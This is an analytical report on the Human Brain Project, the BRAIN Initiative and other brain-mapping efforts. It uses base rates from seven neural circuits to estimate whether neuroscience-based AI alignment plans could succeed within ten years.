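In 2014 Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, and a network of 18 laboratories left. That July, more than 150 scientists signed an open letter urging the Commission to reconsider the project's purpose. They said the project was badly managed and had partly strayed from its scientific course. Pipa and colleagues put the eventual number of signatures at several hundred. In Markram's view, some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

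A mediation committee of 27 people recommended that the project set concrete long-term objectives achievable in the time available, concentrate on fewer activities, and bring back cognitive neuroscience. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the executive committee with a larger body.

From then on the project looked more like a supplier of research tools. In 2016 it opened six computing platforms, including ones for brain simulation and robotics. Katrin Amunts, its scientific research director, admitted that they were "rather independent" at first. In the project's last three years, its researchers worked on combining them into one platform, EBRAINS.

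### What Europe got for €607 million

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. It received €607 million instead of the promised €1 billion. Scientific American reports that €406 million of this came from the EU, while Pipa and colleagues describe the whole amount as EU funding.

One of the largest cellular models it produced was of CA1, part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. An algorithm built the model from microscope images. The model had about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, while a human brain has roughly 17,000 times as many neurons.

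Researchers on the project also simulated whole brains at a coarser scale than individual cells. Their software, The Virtual Brain, can use equations for the activity of large populations of neurons, with connections between regions taken from brain scans. Pipa and colleagues explain that this needs much less computing power, and that most researchers lack the means to simulate large models at the cellular scale.

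Population models may be useful in medicine. Doctors can fit one to an epileptic patient's scans, simulate seizures, and estimate where the real ones start, which could help a surgeon decide what to remove. A trial of this method, EPINOV, began in 2019 and recruited 356 people in 11 French hospitals. Its results were not available when Pipa and colleagues finished their assessment in July 2024. Even if the method works, researchers cannot use these models to answer circuit-level questions, because the models contain no identified neurons.

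The project had more success with its maps. Its atlas of the human brain, based on thin slices of brains from several deceased people, covers more than 200 areas, and researchers used it to identify six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex. The project also gave outside researchers access to two computers modelled on the brain. When it ended, its EBRAINS platform had about 8,500 returning users. In March 2023 the Commission refused a request for €38 million to keep the platform running, but in January 2024 it granted that amount to cover the period until 2026.

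Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five experts writing for the Commission, called these results impressive and said that EBRAINS fulfilled one of the project's primary goals. It had exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. Use of the platform is a reasonable way to judge infrastructure, but it shows little about what anyone learned. The panel acknowledged that the human brain "is still not fully understood" and that linking its smallest parts to behaviour is at an early stage.

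Some of the harshest critics had worked on the project. Yves Frégnac of the French research agency CNRS, still a member in 2023, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf of the University of Göttingen, who had left after signing the 2014 letter, said he would expect a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never part of it, complained that it had no list of reasonable questions and that its goal was in effect "to understand the brain".

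The panel and the critics mostly disagree about which promise to judge the project by. The infrastructure was in the original proposal, so the panel did not invent an easier goal afterwards. But Markram's promise had made the project famous, and he missed it by a wide margin. Hansel's complaint matters most for research on circuits, because without a list of questions, nobody could have said after ten years which ones the project had answered.

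### The American plan

President Obama surprised neuroscientists by mentioning a big brain project in his 2013 State of the Union address and formally launched the BRAIN Initiative that April. Bill Newsome told Weiler that when the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked him to help plan it, he thought the job might be "a fool's errand". He and Cornelia Bargmann, who co-chaired NIH's working group, had about six months to produce a first report. The full plan followed in June 2014 and covered fiscal years 2016 to 2025. The group wanted to spend the first five years mainly on technology and the next five mainly on using it to make discoveries.

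The group set seven goals. The table compares them with the situation in 2024, as Newsome and the initiative's director, John Ngai, described it.

| Goal | What the group hoped for | Situation in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types | A draft census of all major regions of the mouse brain by 2025 | More than 5,000 types found in mice, with draft atlases for other primates and humans |
| Wiring | Circuit diagrams at every scale, from synapses to the whole brain | Complete for the fruit fly, still fragments for mammals |
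| Recording | Activity of complete networks, over long periods and in all brain areas | Hundreds or thousands of neurons in one experiment |
| Intervention | Better tools for controlling neurons, eventually in patients | Precise control in animals, early trials of brain stimulation in people |
| Theory | The principles behind mental processes | Slower progress than Newsome had hoped |
| Human research | Teams of doctors and scientists studying consenting patients | Recordings from patients who speak during brain surgery |
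| Combining the other six | "A comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function" | Not achieved |

The cell census was the clearest success. Ten pilot projects began in 2014, and a larger network took over in 2017. More than 250 researchers examined over 32 million cells and completed the mouse atlas at least a year before the end of the plan. They relied on transcriptomics, which identifies cells by the genes they use. Newsome recalled that a few years into the initiative he "semi-panicked", checked whether the group's report had mentioned the method, and found the word once.

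A census of cell types is still far from explaining a circuit. The 5,000 types differ in which genes they use, and researchers don't yet know what most of them do. The group had also wanted genetic tools for targeting at least 200 types in the mouse, and a programme to develop such tools was still under way in 2024.

Recording improved enormously but did not reach its goal. Newsome mentioned a recent claim, which he said still needed checking, that researchers had recorded a million neurons at once. The working group estimated that a mouse's brain has about 100 million neurons, so this would be about 1% of a complete recording.

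Mapping the brain's wiring is further behind for mammals. By 2024 the initiative had set up a consortium to develop the methods needed to map a whole mammalian brain. Newsome said neuroscientists still disagree about whether they need to map every synapse or only the general patterns of connection.

The BRAIN Initiative deserves only part of the credit for these advances. The working group noted in 2014 that the Allen Institute and the Janelia Research Campus were already mapping cells and connections with private money. Some of the same results might have appeared without the initiative, though probably later.

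### The goal that mattered most

NIH's working group called understanding mental function the "most important outcome" of the effort. The group gave no date for it beyond the plan's ten years, and warned that it did not expect every milestone to be met on time. Ngai wrote in 2024 that "for the most part, we still do not understand the brain's underlying computational logic".

Newsome thinks the hardest part is the neural code, or how patterns of activity carry information. He compares it to colour vision. The eye has three types of cone, each most sensitive to a different range of wavelengths. One type may respond equally to dim red and bright green light, so its activity alone does not reveal the colour. The brain has to compare all three types, and every colour corresponds to a point in a three-dimensional space. With 100,000 neurons instead of three types of cone, the space may have 100,000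 dimensions. Better recordings can capture the patterns of activity in that space, but researchers still have to work out which ones are meaningful and what they mean.

He had also hoped that within ten years researchers would be able to stop at least one brain disease from getting worse. He said they had "solved Alzheimer's disease 30 times in mice" but made very little progress in people. Overall, he said, the initiative had "only set the stage" for a golden age of neuroscience.

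Opinions were similar outside the initiative's leadership. Elizabeth Finkel, of the science magazine Cosmos, asked researchers what the decade had achieved. By then, scientists could use a brain scan to tell which film someone was watching, or the activity of 205 neurons to tell which face a monkey was looking at. Karel Svoboda of the Allen Institute called such feats "parlour tricks", because in many of them a computer only learns which patterns of activity go with which pictures or words. Doris Tsao of the University of California, Berkeley, who did the work on faces, described what is known about the brain, including her own findings, as "trivial".

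### Did the money run out?

The figures do not support one possible excuse, that the United States spent less than the $500 million a year the working group had requested for 2021 to 2025. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives the amounts for 2023 and 2024 and the two sources of funding that add up to the 2022 total.

| Fiscal year | Budget |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $620 million |
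| 2023 | $680 million |
| 2024 | $402 million |
| 2025 | $321 million |
| 2026 | $429 million |

The budget averaged $506 million a year from 2022 to 2025, almost exactly what the group had recommended. But it fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, when laboratories should have been using the new tools to make discoveries. A drop like that does more damage than the average suggests, because a laboratory that has lost its staff cannot go back and spend an earlier year's surplus.

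The BRAIN Initiative's funding is still uncertain. SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that $195 million of the initiative's 2026 budget came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a law that set aside money for medical research. According to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*, this funding stops after the 2026 fiscal year. Unless its regular budget increases, the initiative would then have $234 million, 45% less than in 2026. A group of 150 organisations has asked Congress for $468 million.

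NIH still funds work on circuits. On 31 August 2026 it invited teams of three to six investigators to apply for grants of around $1 million a year. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that teams had 38 days to apply, which one former recipient called "crazy".

### Two narrower projects

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) began in 2016 with money from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Its teams recorded neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then sliced the same tissue and mapped its wiring. They released the data in 2021 and published their main papers in April 2025. NIH's working group had expected this combination of recording and mapping in the plan's first five years, so the data arrived roughly on time and the full analysis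 several years late.

IARPA also wanted the teams to work out the cortex's algorithms and use them to improve machine learning. The 2025 papers describe some rules for how neurons connect, such as a tendency to connect with others that respond to similar things. These rules might be clues to an algorithm, but they do not specify the procedure the cortex follows.

About 20 laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory, which began in 2017, agreed to study a single simple decision in mice, using the same equipment and training. A mouse sees a striped pattern on one side of a screen and turns a small wheel to bring it to the centre. In September 2025 the group published recordings made throughout the mouse's brain during this task. Activity related to the choice and the reward appeared in many regions, including some that researchers would not have thought to check. Recordings cannot show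 which of these regions make the decision, so the next step is to interfere with those regions.

Both projects took eight or nine years from launch to their main publications, even though each covered only one small piece of brain or one task. Other researchers can use the maps they produced, but the projects have not yet explained how the mouse sees or makes decisions.

### Tools, maps and understanding

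The distinction between tools and understanding works well for the BRAIN Initiative, MICrONS and the International Brain Laboratory, but not for Markram's simulated brain or the virtual worm that OpenWorm has been trying to build. Both simulations are tools, but making them faithful requires much of the knowledge they were supposed to provide. To count cell types, researchers had to make one kind of measurement millions of times. To simulate a brain cell by cell, they would need to know the strength of its synapses and the properties of its neurons, which are hard to deduce even for the crab's stomach circuit of about 30 cells.

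The decade also brought some understanding. Svoboda's laboratory has made progress in explaining how a mouse keeps something in mind for a few seconds. In an experiment Finkel describes, Kayvon Daie trained mice to lick to the right for water after a high tone and to the left after a low one. About 50 neurons fired together just before a lick, and when he activated them with light, the mice licked to the right. This experiment causally tested part of an explanation, and Daie has been comparing the results with models, including an attractor model related to the one for the fly's compass.

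Researchers have got further with the fly's sense of direction. Larry Abbott and colleagues worked out that a fly keeps track of its movement by adding vectors, quantities with both a size and a direction. For example, a fly that walks 3 centimetres east and 4 north ends up 5 centimetres from where it started. Finkel reports that the researchers relied on the fly's wiring diagram to work out the circuit. Abbott told her that he can now test theories in flies "with the precision I was used to in physics". The map led to an understanding of one small system that already had a good theory, but not of the whole brain.

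Promises of tools are easier to check than promises of understanding, which explains part of the difference between them. Everyone can agree that an atlas exists, but neuroscientists disagree about what would count as understanding a circuit of 30 neurons, let alone a mind. A project's leaders can also revise a promise about tools to match what they have built, as those of the Human Brain Project did after 2015. If the working group had promised to explain three named circuits by 2025, we could say more exactly how far short the BRAIN Initiative fell.

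The BRAIN Initiative's latest plan will be even harder to check. In November 2025 the initiative published a ten-year road map based on a survey of about 100 people who work for it. The four priorities are combining its databases, developing treatments that target particular circuits, studying the human brain, and using AI and neuroscience to improve each other. In The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*, Joshua Sanes of Harvard, a member of the 2014 working group, guessed that the United States would not achieve these goals in ten years if its politics did not change. Anthony Movshon found the document scientifically reasonable but too vague about how the initiative would reach its goals to give readers something to argue with.

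## What the cases imply for a ten-year neuroscience plan in AI alignment

Markram gave himself ten years to simulate a human brain, and the BRAIN Initiative's planners gave themselves about as long to understand mental function. Neither goal was met. Some people in AI alignment now hope to get something useful from neuroscience in about the same time. A forecaster can judge their plans by the details or by how long similar work has taken.

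### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out. They found that people rely mostly on the first kind, even when they have little of it. Planners therefore underestimate how long their projects will take, an error they named the planning fallacy.

One reason projects run late is that small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of causing a delay, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking how long similar projects usually take instead of imagining particular delays. Forecasters now call this the outside view.

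*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

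Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg found that railways cost 45% more than forecast on average, and that cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. He blames optimism and planners who deliberately make their projects look good to win funding. The second explanation also seems to fit the Human Brain Project.

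*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls choosing a reference class a matter of "both art and science", and says that the hardest part is finding good projects with valid data. A class of all biological research would be too varied to mean much. The ideal class would be social instincts that have already been explained from cells to computation, but there seem to be none. This report uses the seven circuits, from Jeffress's model to the fly's compass, as a compromise.

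The dates for the seven circuits should at least help to rule out unrealistic plans, because the same five milestones apply to every circuit, including those that have not yet reached them all. There is still a case against using the dates to forecast at all, since discoveries are less alike than railways. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little or no useful data about similar cases.

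### Seven cases in one table

The numbers below are years since somebody posed the question. A plus sign marks a case that had not reached the milestone by 2026.

| Case | Question posed | Cells identified | Wiring established | Causal test passed | Computation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl's sound location | 1948 | 30 | 50 at most | Unclear | 50 at most |
| Crab and lobster stomach | 1972 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 54+ (part: 27) |
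| Worm's behaviour | 1973 | 13 | 13 | 12 (touch only) | 53+ (touch: 12) |
| Birdsong | 1976 | 50+ | 50+ | 29 | 50+ |
| Fly's compass | 1995 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 26 |
| Dopamine and reward | 1996 | 29 | 29 | 17 | 30+ |
| AgRP neurons and hunger | 1997 | 1 | 29+ | 8 | 29+ |

Several entries in the table depend on judgement. The table doesn't count the owl's only causal test, because it was too loose. For birdsong and the compass, it uses the earliest test of any part of the circuit. The dates for dopamine's cells and wiring are based on a single 2025 preprint.

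The last column matters most, and in two cases it depends on how much of the question an explanation has to cover. Researchers have explained where the stomach rhythm comes from and how the worm escapes from a touch, but they haven't fully explained either case. The estimate below therefore has a strict version, which counts only fully explained cases, and a generous version, which also counts these two.

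### The ten-year estimate

The simplest way to use unfinished cases is to assume that every year of study has the same small chance of producing the answer. The rate is then the number of cases that reached the milestone divided by the total years under study, including the years spent on cases that are still open. On the strict count, two cases reached the fifth milestone:

rate = 2 ÷ (50 + 54 + 53 + 50 + 26 + 30 + 29) = 2 ÷ 292 = 0.0068 per year

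If the rate is constant, the chance that ten years pass without an answer is e^(−10 × rate). The chance of an answer is the remainder:

1 − e^(−0.068) = 0.066, or about 7%

The next table repeats this for each milestone. Its last column gives the lowest and highest results from leaving out one case at a time.

| Milestone | Cases that reached it | Total years | Rate per year | Chance in ten years | Leaving out one case |
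|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells identified | 6 of 7 | 145 | 0.041 | 34% | 29–47% |
| Wiring established | 5 of 7 | 207 | 0.024 | 21% | 18–27% |
| Causal test passed | 6 of 6 | 96 | 0.063 | 46% | 43–53% |
| Computation explained, strict | 2 of 7 | 292 | 0.0068 | 7% | 4–8% |
| Computation explained, generous | 4 of 7 | 224 | 0.018 | 16% | 13–21% |

So a new question about a circuit has nearly an even chance of getting an answer that passes a causal test within ten years, but only about a 7 to 16% chance of getting a full explanation. Also counting the 2025 preprint as an explanation of dopamine raises that chance to 20%. On the generous count, half of all questions would take longer than 39 years to explain fully.

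The 46% chance of a causal test is the least reliable figure because it leaves out the owl. If the owl is counted as a case still without a proper test after 78 years, the chance drops to 29%.

Leaving out one case at a time makes the results look steadier than they are. With only two successes, luck has a large effect. The usual 95% range for a count of two would put the strict estimate anywhere from 1% to 22%, and the generous one from 5% to 37%. The record isn't enough to distinguish a 5% chance from a 15% chance, but it is hard to reconcile with a 60% chance.

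### Famous cases and changing rates

All seven cases are well known, and circuits often become well known because somebody made progress on them. Kahneman's expert could remember the curriculum teams that gave up, but neuroscience textbooks rarely cover questions that led nowhere. People also tend to date a question from a theory that later did well. We would not date the question to 1948 if Jeffress had been wrong about owls. Both biases make the estimates too high.

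There is some bias the other way. A circuit that one laboratory explains in four years, like the worm's touch response, may never become a famous problem, while a dispute that lasts decades attracts reviews and news stories. Forgotten failures probably outnumber forgotten quick successes, but nobody has counted either.

The choice of animals probably matters more. Researchers picked owls, crabs, worms and flies partly because their circuits were easy to study, but alignment researchers mostly want to know about humans. Two of the seven questions are still open for mammals: how they locate sounds (after 78 years) and how their head-direction cells work (after 31 years). Adding both cases to the pool lowers the ten-year chance to 5% on the strict count and 11% on the generous one.

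The record looks worse for mammals alone. Those two questions, dopamine, and hunger have been studied for a combined 168 years without one full explanation. If the true chance of fully explaining one of them in ten years were above 16%, a run that long without a success would happen less than one time in twenty.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. Nobody can explain a computation before finding the cells, so the chance of an explanation should be close to zero at first and rise later. The touch circuit was the fastest of the seven questions to get even a partial answer, and it took 12 years. So the formula probably overestimates the chance of answering a question posed today within ten years. It may underestimate the chance for a question people have long worked on, unless that question is still open because it is unusually hard.

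### Byrnes's plan

Steve Byrnes wants to find out how human social instincts work and build something like them into AI. He starts from a guess that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do more or less everything people do, will learn by reinforcement as animals do. Its programmers will then have to write a reward function, the rule that scores how well things are going for the AI, and Byrnes thinks they won't know what to write.

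Humans have a reward function, and some humans turn out kind. As Mineault and colleagues describe the plan, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up roughly 96% of the brain by his estimate, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genetically specified circuits in the steering subsystem supply rewards to the learning subsystem. Byrnes proposes to reverse-engineer the circuits behind social and moral feelings, "make some edits", and install the result in an AGI.

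*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, explains why this is difficult. Being insulted can make a person angry, and the anger is presumably innate. But the brain has to learn what an insult is, and it stores that knowledge as unlabelled patterns of activity. A circuit built by genes must somehow recognise the right pattern, even though the genes could not foresee what the brain would learn.

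Byrnes's answer is roughly that simple detectors in the superior colliculus respond to certain sights without learning, and the amygdala learns which patterns in the cortex go with an innate reaction. A learned idea can then set off the reaction by itself. He fairly calls this a sketch. It gives experimenters something to look for, but it is a theory at the first milestone, as Jeffress's was in 1948.

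Starting with a precise theory may help. Both questions that researchers answered in full, about the owl and the fly's compass, began with one, as did the question about dopamine. Those three cases alone give two successes in 106 years, or a 17% chance of success in ten years. However, both successes were in animals the theories were not originally about. Including the mammalian versions of those two questions lowers the chance to 9%.

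Byrnes's plan also aims to explain several things, including compassion, friendship, spite, norm-following and the sense of justice. If these depend on three separate circuits, each with an independent 16% chance of being explained within ten years, the chance of explaining all three in that time is 0.4%. He argues that many of them come from shared machinery. If so, the chance is much higher, but still no more than 16%.

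Byrnes no longer sees neuroscience as the main obstacle. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he writes that he had reached diminishing returns on it and that applying what he knew to alignment was much harder. His biggest worry about the plan is that social instincts may only work well in an agent that runs at human speed, lives among humans and doesn't have much power over them. If so, researchers could fully explain the circuits and still not know how to build a kind AGI.

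### The NeuroAI roadmap

The *NeuroAI for AI Safety* roadmap concedes that neuroscience has historically moved "far too slowly" to affect AI in time, but says that large investments in tools and data could change this. The record of the seven circuits applies to only some of the roadmap's eight routes, because several do not require explaining a circuit.

| Route | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|
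| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Recordings, a model that predicts them, and an explanation of the model |
| Build simulated animals with bodies | Recordings and measurements of behaviour |
| Build detailed models of brains | Wiring maps and the properties of individual neurons |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Experiments on how people think |
| Train AI on brain data | Recordings from people or animals |
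| Imitate evolution's curriculum | Simulated evolution |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | An account of what the brain rewards or tries to minimise |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI | Methods that neuroscientists already have |

The routes that need only recordings or existing methods have better prospects within ten years. The large brain projects were fairly good at delivering tools and data, and an AI laboratory can try a method from neuroscience right away. These routes may not make AI much safer, though, and the dates of past discoveries can't settle that question. Detailed models of brains have worse prospects, because similar projects, such as Markram's simulation and the virtual worm, have needed more knowledge than anyone had.

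The sensory route avoids part of the problem. Neuroscientists have studied the primary visual cortex for more than 70 years and regard it as one of the best understood parts of the brain, yet Mineault and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that 85% of what it does remains unexplained. They would train a neural network, which they call a digital twin, to predict how the cortex's cells respond to any image, and then study the network. This may well produce a good copy within ten years. But Jonas and Kording had a perfect copy of their chip and still couldn't explain it with a neuroscientist's methods.

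Byrnes's plan overlaps with the approach of inferring the brain's loss functions, for which Mineault and colleagues list serious obstacles. What people find rewarding varies with their hunger, their age and the people around them. One way to identify the goal a brain area serves is to train artificial networks on different goals and see which network's activity best matches the brain's. But these match scores have hardly improved in six years, and networks trained on quite different goals can score equally well.

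Another suggestion is to work backwards from dopamine. If dopamine carries the temporal-difference error, δ, rearranging the formula gives the reward:

r = δ + V(now) − γV(next)

If a person's dopamine signals an error of 3 while the value falls from 8 to 6, and γ is 1, the reward must have been 3 + 8 − 6, or 5. In principle, a researcher who knew the values could use this calculation to measure how rewarding it is to help a friend. But this works only if the temporal-difference theory is correct, and after 30 years its supporters are still arguing with Namboodiri about that.

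Mineault and colleagues are more optimistic about two of the seven cases than the record justifies. They call birdsong a "well-characterized example" of how a brain computes a learned reward, although nobody knows how a finch compares his song with his tutor's. They also describe the reward pathways for food as relatively well characterised. That is true compared with social instincts, which they call poorly understood, but neuroscientists still can't say what keeps a mouse eating.

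### Reasons to expect faster progress

Byrnes expects the circuits he cares about to be simple and built in by the genes. The fly's compass is both, and researchers explained it within six years of finding its cells. If the circuits behind social instincts are like the compass, the average of seven mixed cases overestimates how long they will take to explain.

The closer comparison is hunger, which also involves the hypothalamus and is still unexplained. Social instincts are probably more complicated than hunger, because they have to respond to other people's thoughts and feelings. Mineault and colleagues add that most of the brain's cell types are found below the cortex, where Byrnes places the steering subsystem. This supports his view that genes build a lot of specialised machinery there, but it also means researchers have a great many cell types to sort through.

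A better argument is that alignment may not need the fifth milestone. An AI programmer needs to know the rule that produces compassion, meaning its inputs and outputs, but not which neurons carry it out. A causal test might be enough to find that rule, and the chance of passing such a test within ten years was 46%. The programmer can also tolerate mistakes about the brain, as long as the rule works in an AI. For example, Sutton and Barto developed a very useful learning rule without knowing how dopamine neurons perform their computations.

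Causal tests can support the wrong rule, as they did for AgRP neurons until researchers recorded from them. A programmer who had copied the early rule, "active while the animal eats", would have built a different kind of hunger. A similar mistake about compassion might go unnoticed until the AI met a situation that no human had ever been in. If the programmer departs from the human rule on purpose, she can no longer use kind humans as evidence that her rule works. The rule-only version of the plan is more feasible, but someone would have to show by other means that the result is safe.

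The plan's supporters can also say that the research began long ago. Byrnes points out that a great deal of experimental evidence already exists on neuroscience questions. We can roughly test how much this head start is worth by counting the years in the table from when the cells were identified. For dopamine, the count starts in 1990, when researchers already had recordings from the dopamine neurons. Birdsong is excluded because its cells have not all been identified. The remaining six cases give two successes in 182 years on the strict count, and four in 119 on the generous one. This raises the chance of success within ten years to between 10% and 29%.

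It is unclear whether social instincts have that head start. Researchers have begun to trace the circuits that regulate a mouse's need for company, but nobody has identified the cells behind a human's sense of justice. Much of the existing work is also about how animals learn from rewards, while the plan depends on knowing what makes something rewarding.

The remaining hope is that better tools, including AI, will speed up the research. Comparing progress in these cases before and after 2005, when optogenetics arrived, gives a weak test of this.

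| | Before 2005 | From 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 1 success in 171 years | 1 success in 121 years |
| Chance in ten years | 6% | 8% |
| Generous count | 3 successes in 145 years | 1 success in 79 years |
| Chance in ten years | 19% | 12% |

These numbers are far too small to show that the tools made no difference, particularly since researchers had already answered some of the easier questions by 2005. But the dates of full explanations do not yet show a large speed-up. One may come in the next ten years, but it would be a departure from the record so far.

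AI could cause such a break. It already traces neurons and scores birdsong, and a system that could also design experiments and build models would help with the slowest step. The roadmap estimates that the capacity of electrode recordings doubles every 5.2 years and that of imaging every 1.6 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Over ten years, that means gains of about 4-fold for electrodes, 76-fold for imaging and at least 4,000-fold for AI, so analysis could soon improve faster than experiments. But an AI that could do most of a neuroscientist's job might arrive only shortly before the AI that the plan is supposed to make safe.

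Kahneman and Tversky would start from the average for similar projects and move towards the planner's figure only as far as such figures have proved reliable. Suppose a supporter gives the plan a 60% chance of success, similar projects have succeeded 15% of the time, and the forecaster gives the supporter's reasons a weight of 0.3. The estimate is then 15 + 0.3 × (60 − 15), or about 29%. Given how Markram's forecasts turned out, 0.3 seems generous for promises about brain research.

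### How much time the forecasts allow

Whether ten years is the right period depends on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasters disagree by decades. In late July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Some of the gap comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

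The table applies the same rates to these dates and to the roughly ten years that Adam Marblestone allowed. Each range runs from the strict count to the generous one.

| Forecast | Years from 2026 | Chance of explaining a new circuit | Chance if the cells are already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | 2 | 1–4% | 2–7% |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 6 | 4–10% | 6–18% |
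| Marblestone | 10 | 7–16% | 10–29% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 24 | 15–35% | 23–55% |

If the Metaculus forecasters are right, a plan that depends on explaining a new circuit will very probably be too late. It has a fair chance only if AGI does not arrive until the middle of the century, and mainly for circuits whose cells researchers have already found. Alignment researchers would also need some of the time before AGI to turn an explanation into a working reward function, which Byrnes has found harder than the neuroscience.

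Byrnes guesses that today's language models will level off before they become AGI, and that dangerous AGI will come later, from a learning algorithm more like the brain's. If so, his plan has more time than the Metaculus dates suggest. If he is wrong and AGI develops from language models, the deadline comes sooner, and the AGI may not have the kind of reward function he is preparing for.
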